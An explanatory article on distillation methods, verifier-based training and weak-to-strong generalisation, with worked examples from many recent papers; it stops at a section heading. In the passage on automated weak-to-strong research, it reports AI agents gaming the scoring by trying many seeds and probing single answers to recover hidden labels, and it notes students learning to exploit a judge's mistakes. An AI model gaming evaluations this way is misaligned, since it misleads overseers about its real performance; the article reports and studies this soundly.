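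In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8B model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines suggest that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy afterwards takes little. Copying therefore saves compute only after someone has already run the search.

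Copying the teacher also needed very few problems. A student model distilled on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem roughly matched the teacher's AIME score, whereas repeated reinforcement learning on one problem often teaches a model to memorise the answer.

On-policy distillation can also teach a model to reason more briefly. LMSYS (2026) started with a teacher trained with RLVR to reason briefly, which averaged 6,248 tokens per answer, against 18,675 for the original model. Distilling from this teacher shortened the original model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy, even though distillation gave no reward for correct answers.

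The scores above are from 2025, and current models do far better. A more recent comparison, *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026), also gives the teacher a smaller advantage. Chen and Pang trained two small Qwen models on the same mathematics problems, with an 8B teacher that averages 44.0% on the three tests they used.

| Training signal | Attempts per problem | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
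| None | – | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| Teacher | 1 | 27.5% | 34.6% |
| Verifier | 1 | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Verifier | 8 | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Both | 1 | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| Both | 8 | 29.9% | 37.6% |

With one attempt per problem, the teacher was slightly more useful than the verifier. With eight attempts, the verifier was at least as useful as the teacher, though the algorithm also changed. Using both signals with one attempt worked better than using the verifier alone with eight. Distillation did less well here than in the 2025 comparisons, perhaps because the teacher was much weaker than R1 and the students had not first trained on the teacher's solutions.

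### Merging several specialist teachers

Recent model reports describe training several specialists and distilling them into one model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each area, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student then wrote its own answers in all the areas and learned from the experts' probabilities. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers in this process.

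The alternatives are to average the experts' weights or to fine-tune one model on each area in turn. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which merges five experts, both methods often cause a "see-saw effect", where improving the model in one area makes it worse in another.

Adding teachers doesn't have to add much computation, because each problem goes to only one of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, too many to fit on the GPUs together. The developers kept one teacher on the GPUs at a time, stored the rest in ordinary memory, and grouped the student's answers by teacher to reduce swapping.

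The verifier often has no role in this last stage. *Motif 3* (2026) switched off the verifier's rewards while merging seven specialists, but MiMo-V2-Flash, another 2026 model, can combine those rewards with the teachers' scores. Not all specialists need a verifier, either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an expert in reasoning and tool use with one trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

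These reports show that the method is popular, but not that it is necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on teacher-written text did just as well, and averaging the weights achieved most of the gain.

Learning from new teachers can also make a student forget older skills. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. Thinking Machines tested this idea on an 8B model it had trained on internal company documents mixed with chat data. That training raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-question score to 41%.

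### Where each signal fails

A verifier teaches nothing when all the attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean and every GRPO score is zero. The same happens when all of them succeed. With 16 attempts per problem, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the chance of at least one success falls quickly as problems get harder:

| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
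| Chance of at least one success in 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |

Developers therefore have to choose problems that suit the student. Alibaba looked for the hardest problems Qwen3 could still learn from, and used only 3,995 in this stage of its training.

Verifiers also cover a limited range of tasks. DeepSeek found that they work well for short, definite answers but not for creative writing or open-ended questions. A model that judges quality can replace the verifier, but long training can teach the student to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek used rewards from such a judge only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

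A teacher can give feedback on any task, including problems the student never solves. But its scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, which is why the teacher in the frying-pan example accepted a wrong answer. This training also doesn't reward the student for surpassing its teacher, because an answer better than the teacher's counts as disagreement.

On-policy distillation is also slow when reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, because the student has to write new text throughout training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, found that the training signal is stronger near the beginning of an answer. Stopping the student early can save time. RLVR can't stop early, because the verifier needs a final answer.

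Small students may also learn badly from very strong reasoners. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5B parameters, solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's claim that this model beats the best closed models holds only for mathematics. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 49.9% for GPT-4o, and 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, against 32.9%. The 32B student beat GPT-4o on both.

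A small student copies the length of a strong model's reasoning as well as its content, which is part of the difficulty. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B student with a 14B teacher. When answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, distillation lowered the student's score on a set of mathematics problems from 27.5% to 25.1%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it raised the score from 41.1% to 49.8%. The student had learned to write longer solutions, so the shorter limit probably cut many of them off. But its score for following instructions fell by about 6 points under both limits, so length doesn't explain all the damage.

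The capacity gap may also play a part, as may a strong teacher's poor guidance once the student has made a mistake.

### Letting the verifier decide when to trust the teacher

Simply adding the losses from the two signals helps little. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, report only marginal gains from adding GRPO to distillation, because the two signals remain separate and can conflict. Other 2026 methods use the verifier's mark to change how the student learns from the teacher.

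Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, do this for each token. In the most common form of on-policy distillation, the reward for a token is

$$r = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

A token's reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it a lower one. Lin and colleagues keep only positive rewards in correct attempts and only negative rewards in wrong ones, and set the rest to zero.

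Suppose the student makes two attempts at the coat problem. One begins with the word "Try" and reaches £100 by trial and error. The other adds 20% and gets £96. The table shows two tokens from each attempt, with invented probabilities.

| Attempt | Token | Student | Teacher | Reward in plain distillation | Reward with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Try" | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 | 0 |
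| Right | "100" | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | "add" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Wrong | "96" | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.31 | 0 |

Plain distillation wrongly discourages trial and error, which worked here, because the teacher would have used algebra. It also wrongly encourages "96", which the teacher would predict because it follows from the previous line. The verifier's mark corrects both errors and keeps the useful penalty on "add".

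To work through that penalty, suppose the student's only choices at that point are "add" and "divide", each with a probability of 0.5, and that training adjusts the logits directly with a step size of 0.1. The logit of the chosen token changes by the step size times the reward times one minus its probability:

$$0.1 \times (-2.30) \times (1 - 0.5) = -0.115$$

The logit of "divide" rises by the same amount, so the gap between the two logits is now 0.23. After this one update, the probability of "add" has fallen from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e^0.23), or 0.44, and the probability of "divide", the right operation, has risen from 0.5 to 0.56.

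Lin and colleagues report that this rule beats plain distillation on six reasoning benchmarks. The rule is still crude. If an attempt goes wrong only in its last line, the rule ignores the teacher's approval of the earlier, correct steps and penalizes any correct step where the student was more confident than the teacher.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues apply a similar test to whole attempts. They keep a correct attempt only if the teacher gives it a higher overall probability than the student does, and a wrong attempt only if the teacher gives it a lower one. Judging by the table's two tokens from each attempt, this rule would discard the right attempt (−1.79 + 0.41 = −1.38) and keep the wrong one (−2.30 + 0.31 = −1.99), including the teacher's positive score for "96". Even so, the 1.5B student averaged 46.9 over six benchmarks with this rule, compared with 44.0 with plain distillation.

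Shi and colleagues calculate how well the teacher and the verifier agree on each problem. For a group of attempts, they take the correlation *c* between the verifier's marks and the teacher's preference for each attempt, relative to a reference model. The student then learns towards the target

$$q \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1+\lambda c}\; p_{\text{ref}}^{\,-\lambda c}$$

where λ sets how much the correlation matters. Suppose the teacher gives "divide" a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3, and "add" is the only alternative. If λ*c* is 0.5, the target for "divide" becomes 0.74, so the student moves beyond its teacher in a direction that the verifier supports. If λ*c* is −0.5, the target falls to 0.45. When every attempt fails, there is no correlation to calculate, but the student can still learn from ordinary distillation. The method improved on plain distillation in two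 teacher–student pairs tested on eight mathematics benchmarks.

In Chen and Pang's method, the verifier sets the average score for an attempt, and the teacher only distributes it among the tokens. With one attempt per problem, this raised the 1.7B student from 25.7% to 29.3%, whereas adding an ordinary distillation loss to reinforcement learning reached only 26.1%. Distilling first and then using the verifier reached 28.4%, so most of the gain is available without the new method.

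In *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) estimate how the teacher's token scores affect the student's rewards before using them for training. They make a trial update to the student, have it attempt new problems, and calculate which scores raised or lowered its rewards. They then undo the trial and repeat the update with new weights on the scores, which can reverse the effect of some of them. A 1.7B student reached 54.7% on a set of programming problems, 8.7 points above the best competing method. Each update needs twice as many attempts, so the comparison gave the other methods twice as many updates.

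### A teacher that has seen the solution

These methods all need a separate teacher, but on-policy self-distillation uses the same model as the teacher, with the correct solution added to its prompt. The student attempts the coat problem without the solution. A copy with "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100" in its prompt then scores each token of the attempt, and gives "add" a low probability because it conflicts with the solution. The student gets feedback on each token even when every attempt fails, and the two copies always share a tokenizer.

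A teacher that knows the answer has the same weakness as the driving teacher with a hidden pedestrian. It can give "100" a high probability before the working has justified it, and the student may learn to state answers that it has no way of reaching. *H2SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also points to unstable training, and tries to limit both problems by using the teacher differently for right and wrong attempts. When an attempt is right, the verifier sets the direction of the update and the teacher only adjusts its size for each token. When an attempt is wrong, the student learns directly from a teacher that has seen a hint. The table gives the accuracy of a 30B model on three kinds of logic puzzle and on mathematics.

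| Training | Sudoku | Calcudoku | Arrow Maze | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 35.2% | 15.6% | 61.7% |
| GRPO | 21.5% | 40.0% | 15.7% | 69.2% |
| Self-distillation | 26.0% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 63.4% |
| Cai and colleagues' combination | 62.5% | 44.0% | 24.2% | 69.9% |

Ordinary self-distillation made the model worse on two of the three puzzles. The combination did best everywhere, but on mathematics it beat GRPO by less than a point. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote hints for both self-distillation methods, while GRPO had none. The gain on Sudoku therefore comes partly from the stronger model's hints and partly from a better way of learning from them.

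Results also vary with how the model already reasons. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), an 8B model started at 19.5% accuracy and stayed near 20% with GRPO. Ordinary self-distillation raised its accuracy to about 30%, and the paper's own version raised it to 66%. That version also lengthened the model's answers from about 3,900 tokens to more than 17,000, so much of the improvement probably came from longer reasoning.

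*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that self-distillation worsened long reasoning in five models that already reasoned at length before answering. One plausible explanation is that a teacher given the solution doesn't need to explore or double-check, so its scores discourage these behaviours, which a model needs when it doesn't know the answer.

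## What happens when the only teacher is weaker than the student?

Suppose a future model writes a million lines of code that no person can follow, and its developer wants to train it to report honestly whether the code is safe. No stronger model exists to teach it, and no verifier can check its answer. The developer could get labels only from people or from smaller models that people trust, and both would understand the code less well than the model being trained.

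To study this problem before it arises, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of human supervisors and trained a much larger model on its labels (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). The larger model usually became more accurate than its teacher, a result they call weak-to-strong generalisation. Some students described earlier, such as those trained on car photographs, also outperformed their teachers, but here the researchers deliberately chose a weaker teacher.

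### The experiment and its measure

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, using half of the training examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning what the student could have achieved with correct labels.

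The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

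Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels.

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size |
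| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The last task is called reward modelling because developers use the predictions as rewards when they train chatbots. It is the closest of the three to what human supervisors do today, so its poor result matters most. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman models unless the method improves.

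They found partial remedies for two of the tasks. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess but brought little improvement on the language questions and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the chatbot conversations without showing it which answers people preferred, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

A high PGR doesn't always mean that the weak labels taught the student much. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a 1B teacher that answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. A 13B student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on ground truth. The trained student's PGR is 0.83, but the untrained student's was already 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's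 score, which gives only 0.12. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### The confidence loss

A student trained on weak labels also learns some of the teacher's mistakes. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues mixed each label with the student's own current answer. On a true-or-false question, the student's training target becomes

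$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\hat{q}$$

where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's probability of "true" and $\hat{q}$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.4 and reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

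With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable. The method is also hard to use for open-ended text because it sets the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch count as "true", which requires a task with few possible answers and a known balance between them.

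### Why a student can beat its teacher

A pretrained student has already learned much of what it needs for the task, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude teacher that labels a film or product review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences makes fewer mistakes than the rule and can also classify reviews that contain neither word.

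The rule would wrongly label "an incredible waste of money" as positive. But to the pretrained student, this review resembles many other complaints, most of which are labelled correctly. A student that gives similar answers to similar inputs can't copy the mistake without also getting some of those complaints wrong. The proof by Hunter Lang and colleagues depends on this pattern, which they call expansion. It requires that inputs with wrong or missing labels have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

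A student can also learn to use evidence that its teacher can't. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, use the example of recognising a dog by its face, which is easy, or by its tail, which is harder. A teacher that recognises only faces will correctly label photographs that show both, and the student can learn from these that tails also indicate dogs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) uses the term "overlap points" for examples that contain both easy and hard evidence.

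Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much a student must gain in a simplified setting:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The errors are mean squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. For example, suppose the truth is *y* = 2*x* and the student can draw only straight lines. It fits the line that comes closest to the teacher's three answers:

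| *x* | −1 | 0 | 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Teacher | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Student | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The teacher's errors are 2, −1 and 2, which is a steady error of 1 plus a zigzag of 1, −2 and 1. The student is a straight line, so it can shift upwards to copy the steady error but can't follow the zigzag. The mean squared misfit between student and teacher is 2, which is the teacher's mean squared error of 3 minus the student's of 1.

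The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This holds if training changes only a network's last layer, but generally not if it changes all the weights.
- One of those functions is exactly correct.
- The student finds the function that fits the teacher best over all possible inputs.

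The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's function is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher's, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and to the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

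The third assumption matters most for interpreting the misfit. If the truth were a curve, the student might disagree with the teacher because it couldn't learn the teacher's correct answers. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with extra error terms, for limited data and a student that can only come close to the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss and partly relaxes the convexity assumption.

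Burns and colleagues' experiments also show that the type of error matters. They gave students labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a teacher that used some of the student's own features, the student hardly improved on its labels, because it could easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

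A large network can eventually learn even those of its teacher's mistakes that are hard to fit. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point would have given a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end, but finding that point required ground truth. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, a student in their simplified model can reach almost zero error while still disagreeing with some of its weak labels. When they kept training the student until it fitted every weak label, its error rose to about the teacher's level.

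### Deciding which weak labels to trust

If a developer could tell which weak labels are correct, the student could train on those alone. Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimate this with a trust function, a small network that takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer as input and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers, use it to score the teacher's answers to a different set of questions, and keep the labels with the highest scores.

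The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The OLMo students learned from the 1B teacher described above, and the Qwen students from a 0.6B teacher that scored 52.6%.

| Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
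| Qwen 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Training on trusted labels worked almost as well as training on the same number of correct ones, which is less surprising given that about 98% of the labels the trust function kept from the Qwen teacher were correct. On AIME mathematics problems, where the teacher scored 4.3%, choosing which labels to trust mattered less. An 8B student rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with random weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with ground truth.

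The trust function needs ground truth for questions of a similar kind. It worked when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it on another, but was less reliable when they then used it on chess. It would therefore help a developer who can check easier questions of the same type, but not one who has no correct answers.

The student can also use the teacher's labels only where it needs them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hao Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR with GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14B Qwen student.

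| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The confidence loss made the BoolQ student worse than its teacher, so trusting a student's own answers can hurt performance. Selecting labels avoided this but left most of the gap open on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It also requires labelled questions from another task, to teach the student to recognise which questions it can answer correctly.

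### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate of several weak teachers can be the wrong choice, because a teacher's errors affect the student's accuracy only if the student inherits them.

The straight-line student shows why. Suppose one teacher's errors on the three inputs are 2, −4 and 2, and another's are 1, 1 and 1. Their mean squared errors are 8 and 1, so the second teacher is more accurate. But the best line through the first teacher's answers is exactly correct, while the best line through the second's is off by 1 on every input.

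Without any correct labels, the developer couldn't tell which of two students that draw parallel lines was right. Li and Cai prove that the same problem can arise even with unlimited unlabelled data. With a few correct labels, the developer can choose between them, and the number needed depends on the number of teachers being compared rather than on the size of the student's representation. These results cover the squared loss and students that learn linearly, such as a network in which only the last layer changes. Nobody has shown that they hold when training changes a whole language model.

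### Some methods never reach the right answer

Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the student improves on its teacher, but not that it becomes correct. In the straight-line example, the student remains off by 1 no matter how many of the teacher's answers it trains on.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for two popular methods: direct training on weak labels and label refinement. In refinement, the developer puts the weak teacher's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, has the strong model write new answers, and trains on those. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model has several hidden ways of answering, which they call concepts, and that alignment only changes how often it uses each.

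Suppose the developer wants the model always to use one concept, but the weak examples are imperfect and lead it to use a different one 10% of the time. Then 10% of the refined answers will come from the wrong concept, no matter how many questions the model answers. The method is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't bring it to the right answer. Somerstep and colleagues also prove that a consistent method exists, which works back from the mixture to the concepts behind it. But they describe it as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

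*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions in a test on school mathematics. It also found that strong models copied their weak teachers' mistakes, which limited the strong models' accuracy. These results look much worse than Burns and colleagues' results on language questions. One possible reason is that a written solution gives the student far more of the teacher's faulty reasoning to imitate than a yes-or-no label does.

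### Using AI agents to look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to automate this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5B teacher model and a 4B student model predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods while sharing results. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

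One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each question and combines its label with the strong model's initial opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, but the teacher chooses B and is right about such questions 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.61$$

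so A remains the more likely answer. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 0.21. The student trains on these probabilities, and its improved answers then replace the initial opinion in the next round.

The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents' methods could do without ground truth. The agents never received the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. Some agents exploited this access openly, by trying many random seeds and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by changing one answer at a time and using the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

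Tests on other tasks are better evidence. After some tuning, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

The team also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the model's priors were too weak to correct many labels, and that a better way of eliciting them might help. So far, the large gains have come only from small models.

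### Would this work with human supervisors?

These experiments use questions that people can already answer, so the strong model may have read similar questions and answers during pretraining. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this concern with a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. They trained a new last layer on labels from AlexNet, an older classifier that was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of 0.42. This shows that a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining, but people still find this task easy.

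The difference in mistakes is more serious. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, so a very capable one may predict human errors much better than GPT-4 could predict those of a small model. It could then learn to answer as its supervisors would, even where they are wrong and it could have answered correctly. Burns and colleagues simulated an extreme case by including the weak teacher's answer in every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

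In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students. This is encouraging, but those students had no special reason to be good at imitating small models. Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren supervise current models, which would test the effect of real human errors on questions whose answers adults know.

A developer without ground truth also can't calculate the PGR. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that this makes weak-to-strong generalisation hard to verify in the cases that matter most. One response is to train on easier questions that people can label correctly and hope the model generalises to harder ones. In Burns and colleagues' tests, large models trained this way often did well on language questions. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but on the hardest puzzles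 the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model has no long-term goals of its own and isn't trying to deceive its supervisors. Their methods are meant to bring out such a model's knowledge, and none of their experiments tests a student that deliberately hides it.

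## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student copy?

A student averages out its teacher's random mistakes but learns the consistent ones. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* proves this for linear regression. If a student with *p* features trains on *N* of the teacher's answers, its expected squared error is roughly

$$(\text{teacher's consistent error})^2 + \frac{p\,\sigma_T^2}{N}$$

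where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the random part of the teacher's answers.

Suppose a teacher values houses £10,000 too high on average, with a random error of about £20,000 on each house, and a student learns the typical price in one street from those valuations. With four valuations, the random errors and the £10,000 bias contribute equally to the student's expected squared error. With 400, the random errors contribute only 1% as much as the bias, but the student's estimate is still about £10,000 too high.

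A mistake can also be unpredictable in any single answer but occur at a consistent rate. If a teacher leaves the last item off one list in five at random, training on more of its lists only teaches the student that rate more precisely.

### A teacher that ends its lists early

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end lists early and measured which students copied the mistake. In the task, a model sees eight items, such as products that match a shopping search, and writes a list with a score for each. The researchers removed the eighth item from about one in five of the lists they used to fine-tune each teacher. The teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their own lists early. The students had learned from complete lists and made this mistake at most once in 808 attempts.

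Li and colleagues then trained the students with two versions of on-policy distillation that differed only in the direction of the KL divergence. With forward KL, the student trained towards a token drawn from the teacher's probabilities at each point in the list. With reverse KL, the teacher scored the tokens the student had written. They did three to five runs per version, each lasting 42 steps of 128 prompts.

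The table shows how much each student's error rate rose, in percentage points. The last column gives the result of ordinary fine-tuning on lists the teacher wrote.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Teacher-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5 |
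| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

The last column isn't a matched comparison, because those students started from the pretrained model and trained for 71 steps. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3 student from the same starting point for the same 42 steps, its error rate still rose by 10.1 points. The students trained with reverse KL also learned something from the teacher, since they moved closer to it in other parts of the list, mainly the scores.

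The same difference appeared when the teacher repeated a product's ID, and when it wrote database queries that returned two rows instead of one. With a longer mistake, the forward-KL students learned where the teacher went wrong but not what it wrote there. One teacher replaced the seventh product's ID with a fixed ten-token string in 18.5% of its lists. No student learned the string, but the forward-KL students wrote some other nonexistent ID there in 12.3% of their lists.

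### Why the direction of the KL matters

After the seventh item, the student either closes the list or continues. Let *q* be the teacher's probability of closing it and *p* the student's. Training changes the student's log-odds of closing, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If this decision were independent of all the others, the average change per visit, for a learning rate of η, would be

$$\text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

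$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

With *q* = 0.2, *p* = 0.0007 and η = 1, these come to

$$2 \times (0.2 - 0.0007) = 0.399$$

$$2 \times 0.0007 \times 0.9993 \times (-1.39 + 7.26) = 0.0082$$

so forward KL starts out almost fifty times as strong. With reverse KL, the student gets feedback only on tokens it writes. The teacher would reward it heavily for closing the list, but the student does so only seven times in 10,000. With forward KL, the teacher chooses the target and picks "close" one time in five.

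Reverse KL becomes much stronger once the student makes the mistake more often:

| Student's error rate | 0.07% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.340 | 0.200 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0082 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.146 |

Both formulas equal zero when *p* = *q*, so training with either should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate, and reverse KL would only delay this.

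Li and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the size of the update at this one decision. When they enlarged reverse KL's update to the size of forward KL's, the Qwen3 students ended about 20% of their lists early and the Llama students 24%. Just tripling it raised Qwen3's rate to 7%. When they shrank forward KL's update to the size of reverse KL's, the rate fell to 9% for Qwen3 and zero for Llama. This is strong evidence that how often students end lists early depends mainly on the size of the update at that decision.

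The formula is much worse at predicting how quickly the student picks up the mistake. It predicts a rise of 1.7 points for Qwen3 after 42 steps of reverse KL, where the experiment found almost none. It also predicts that no run would pick up the mistake within 210 steps, though some did. These errors probably occur because a real model uses the same weights for all its decisions, so training on other parts of the list also affects this one.

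### When reverse KL copies the mistake too

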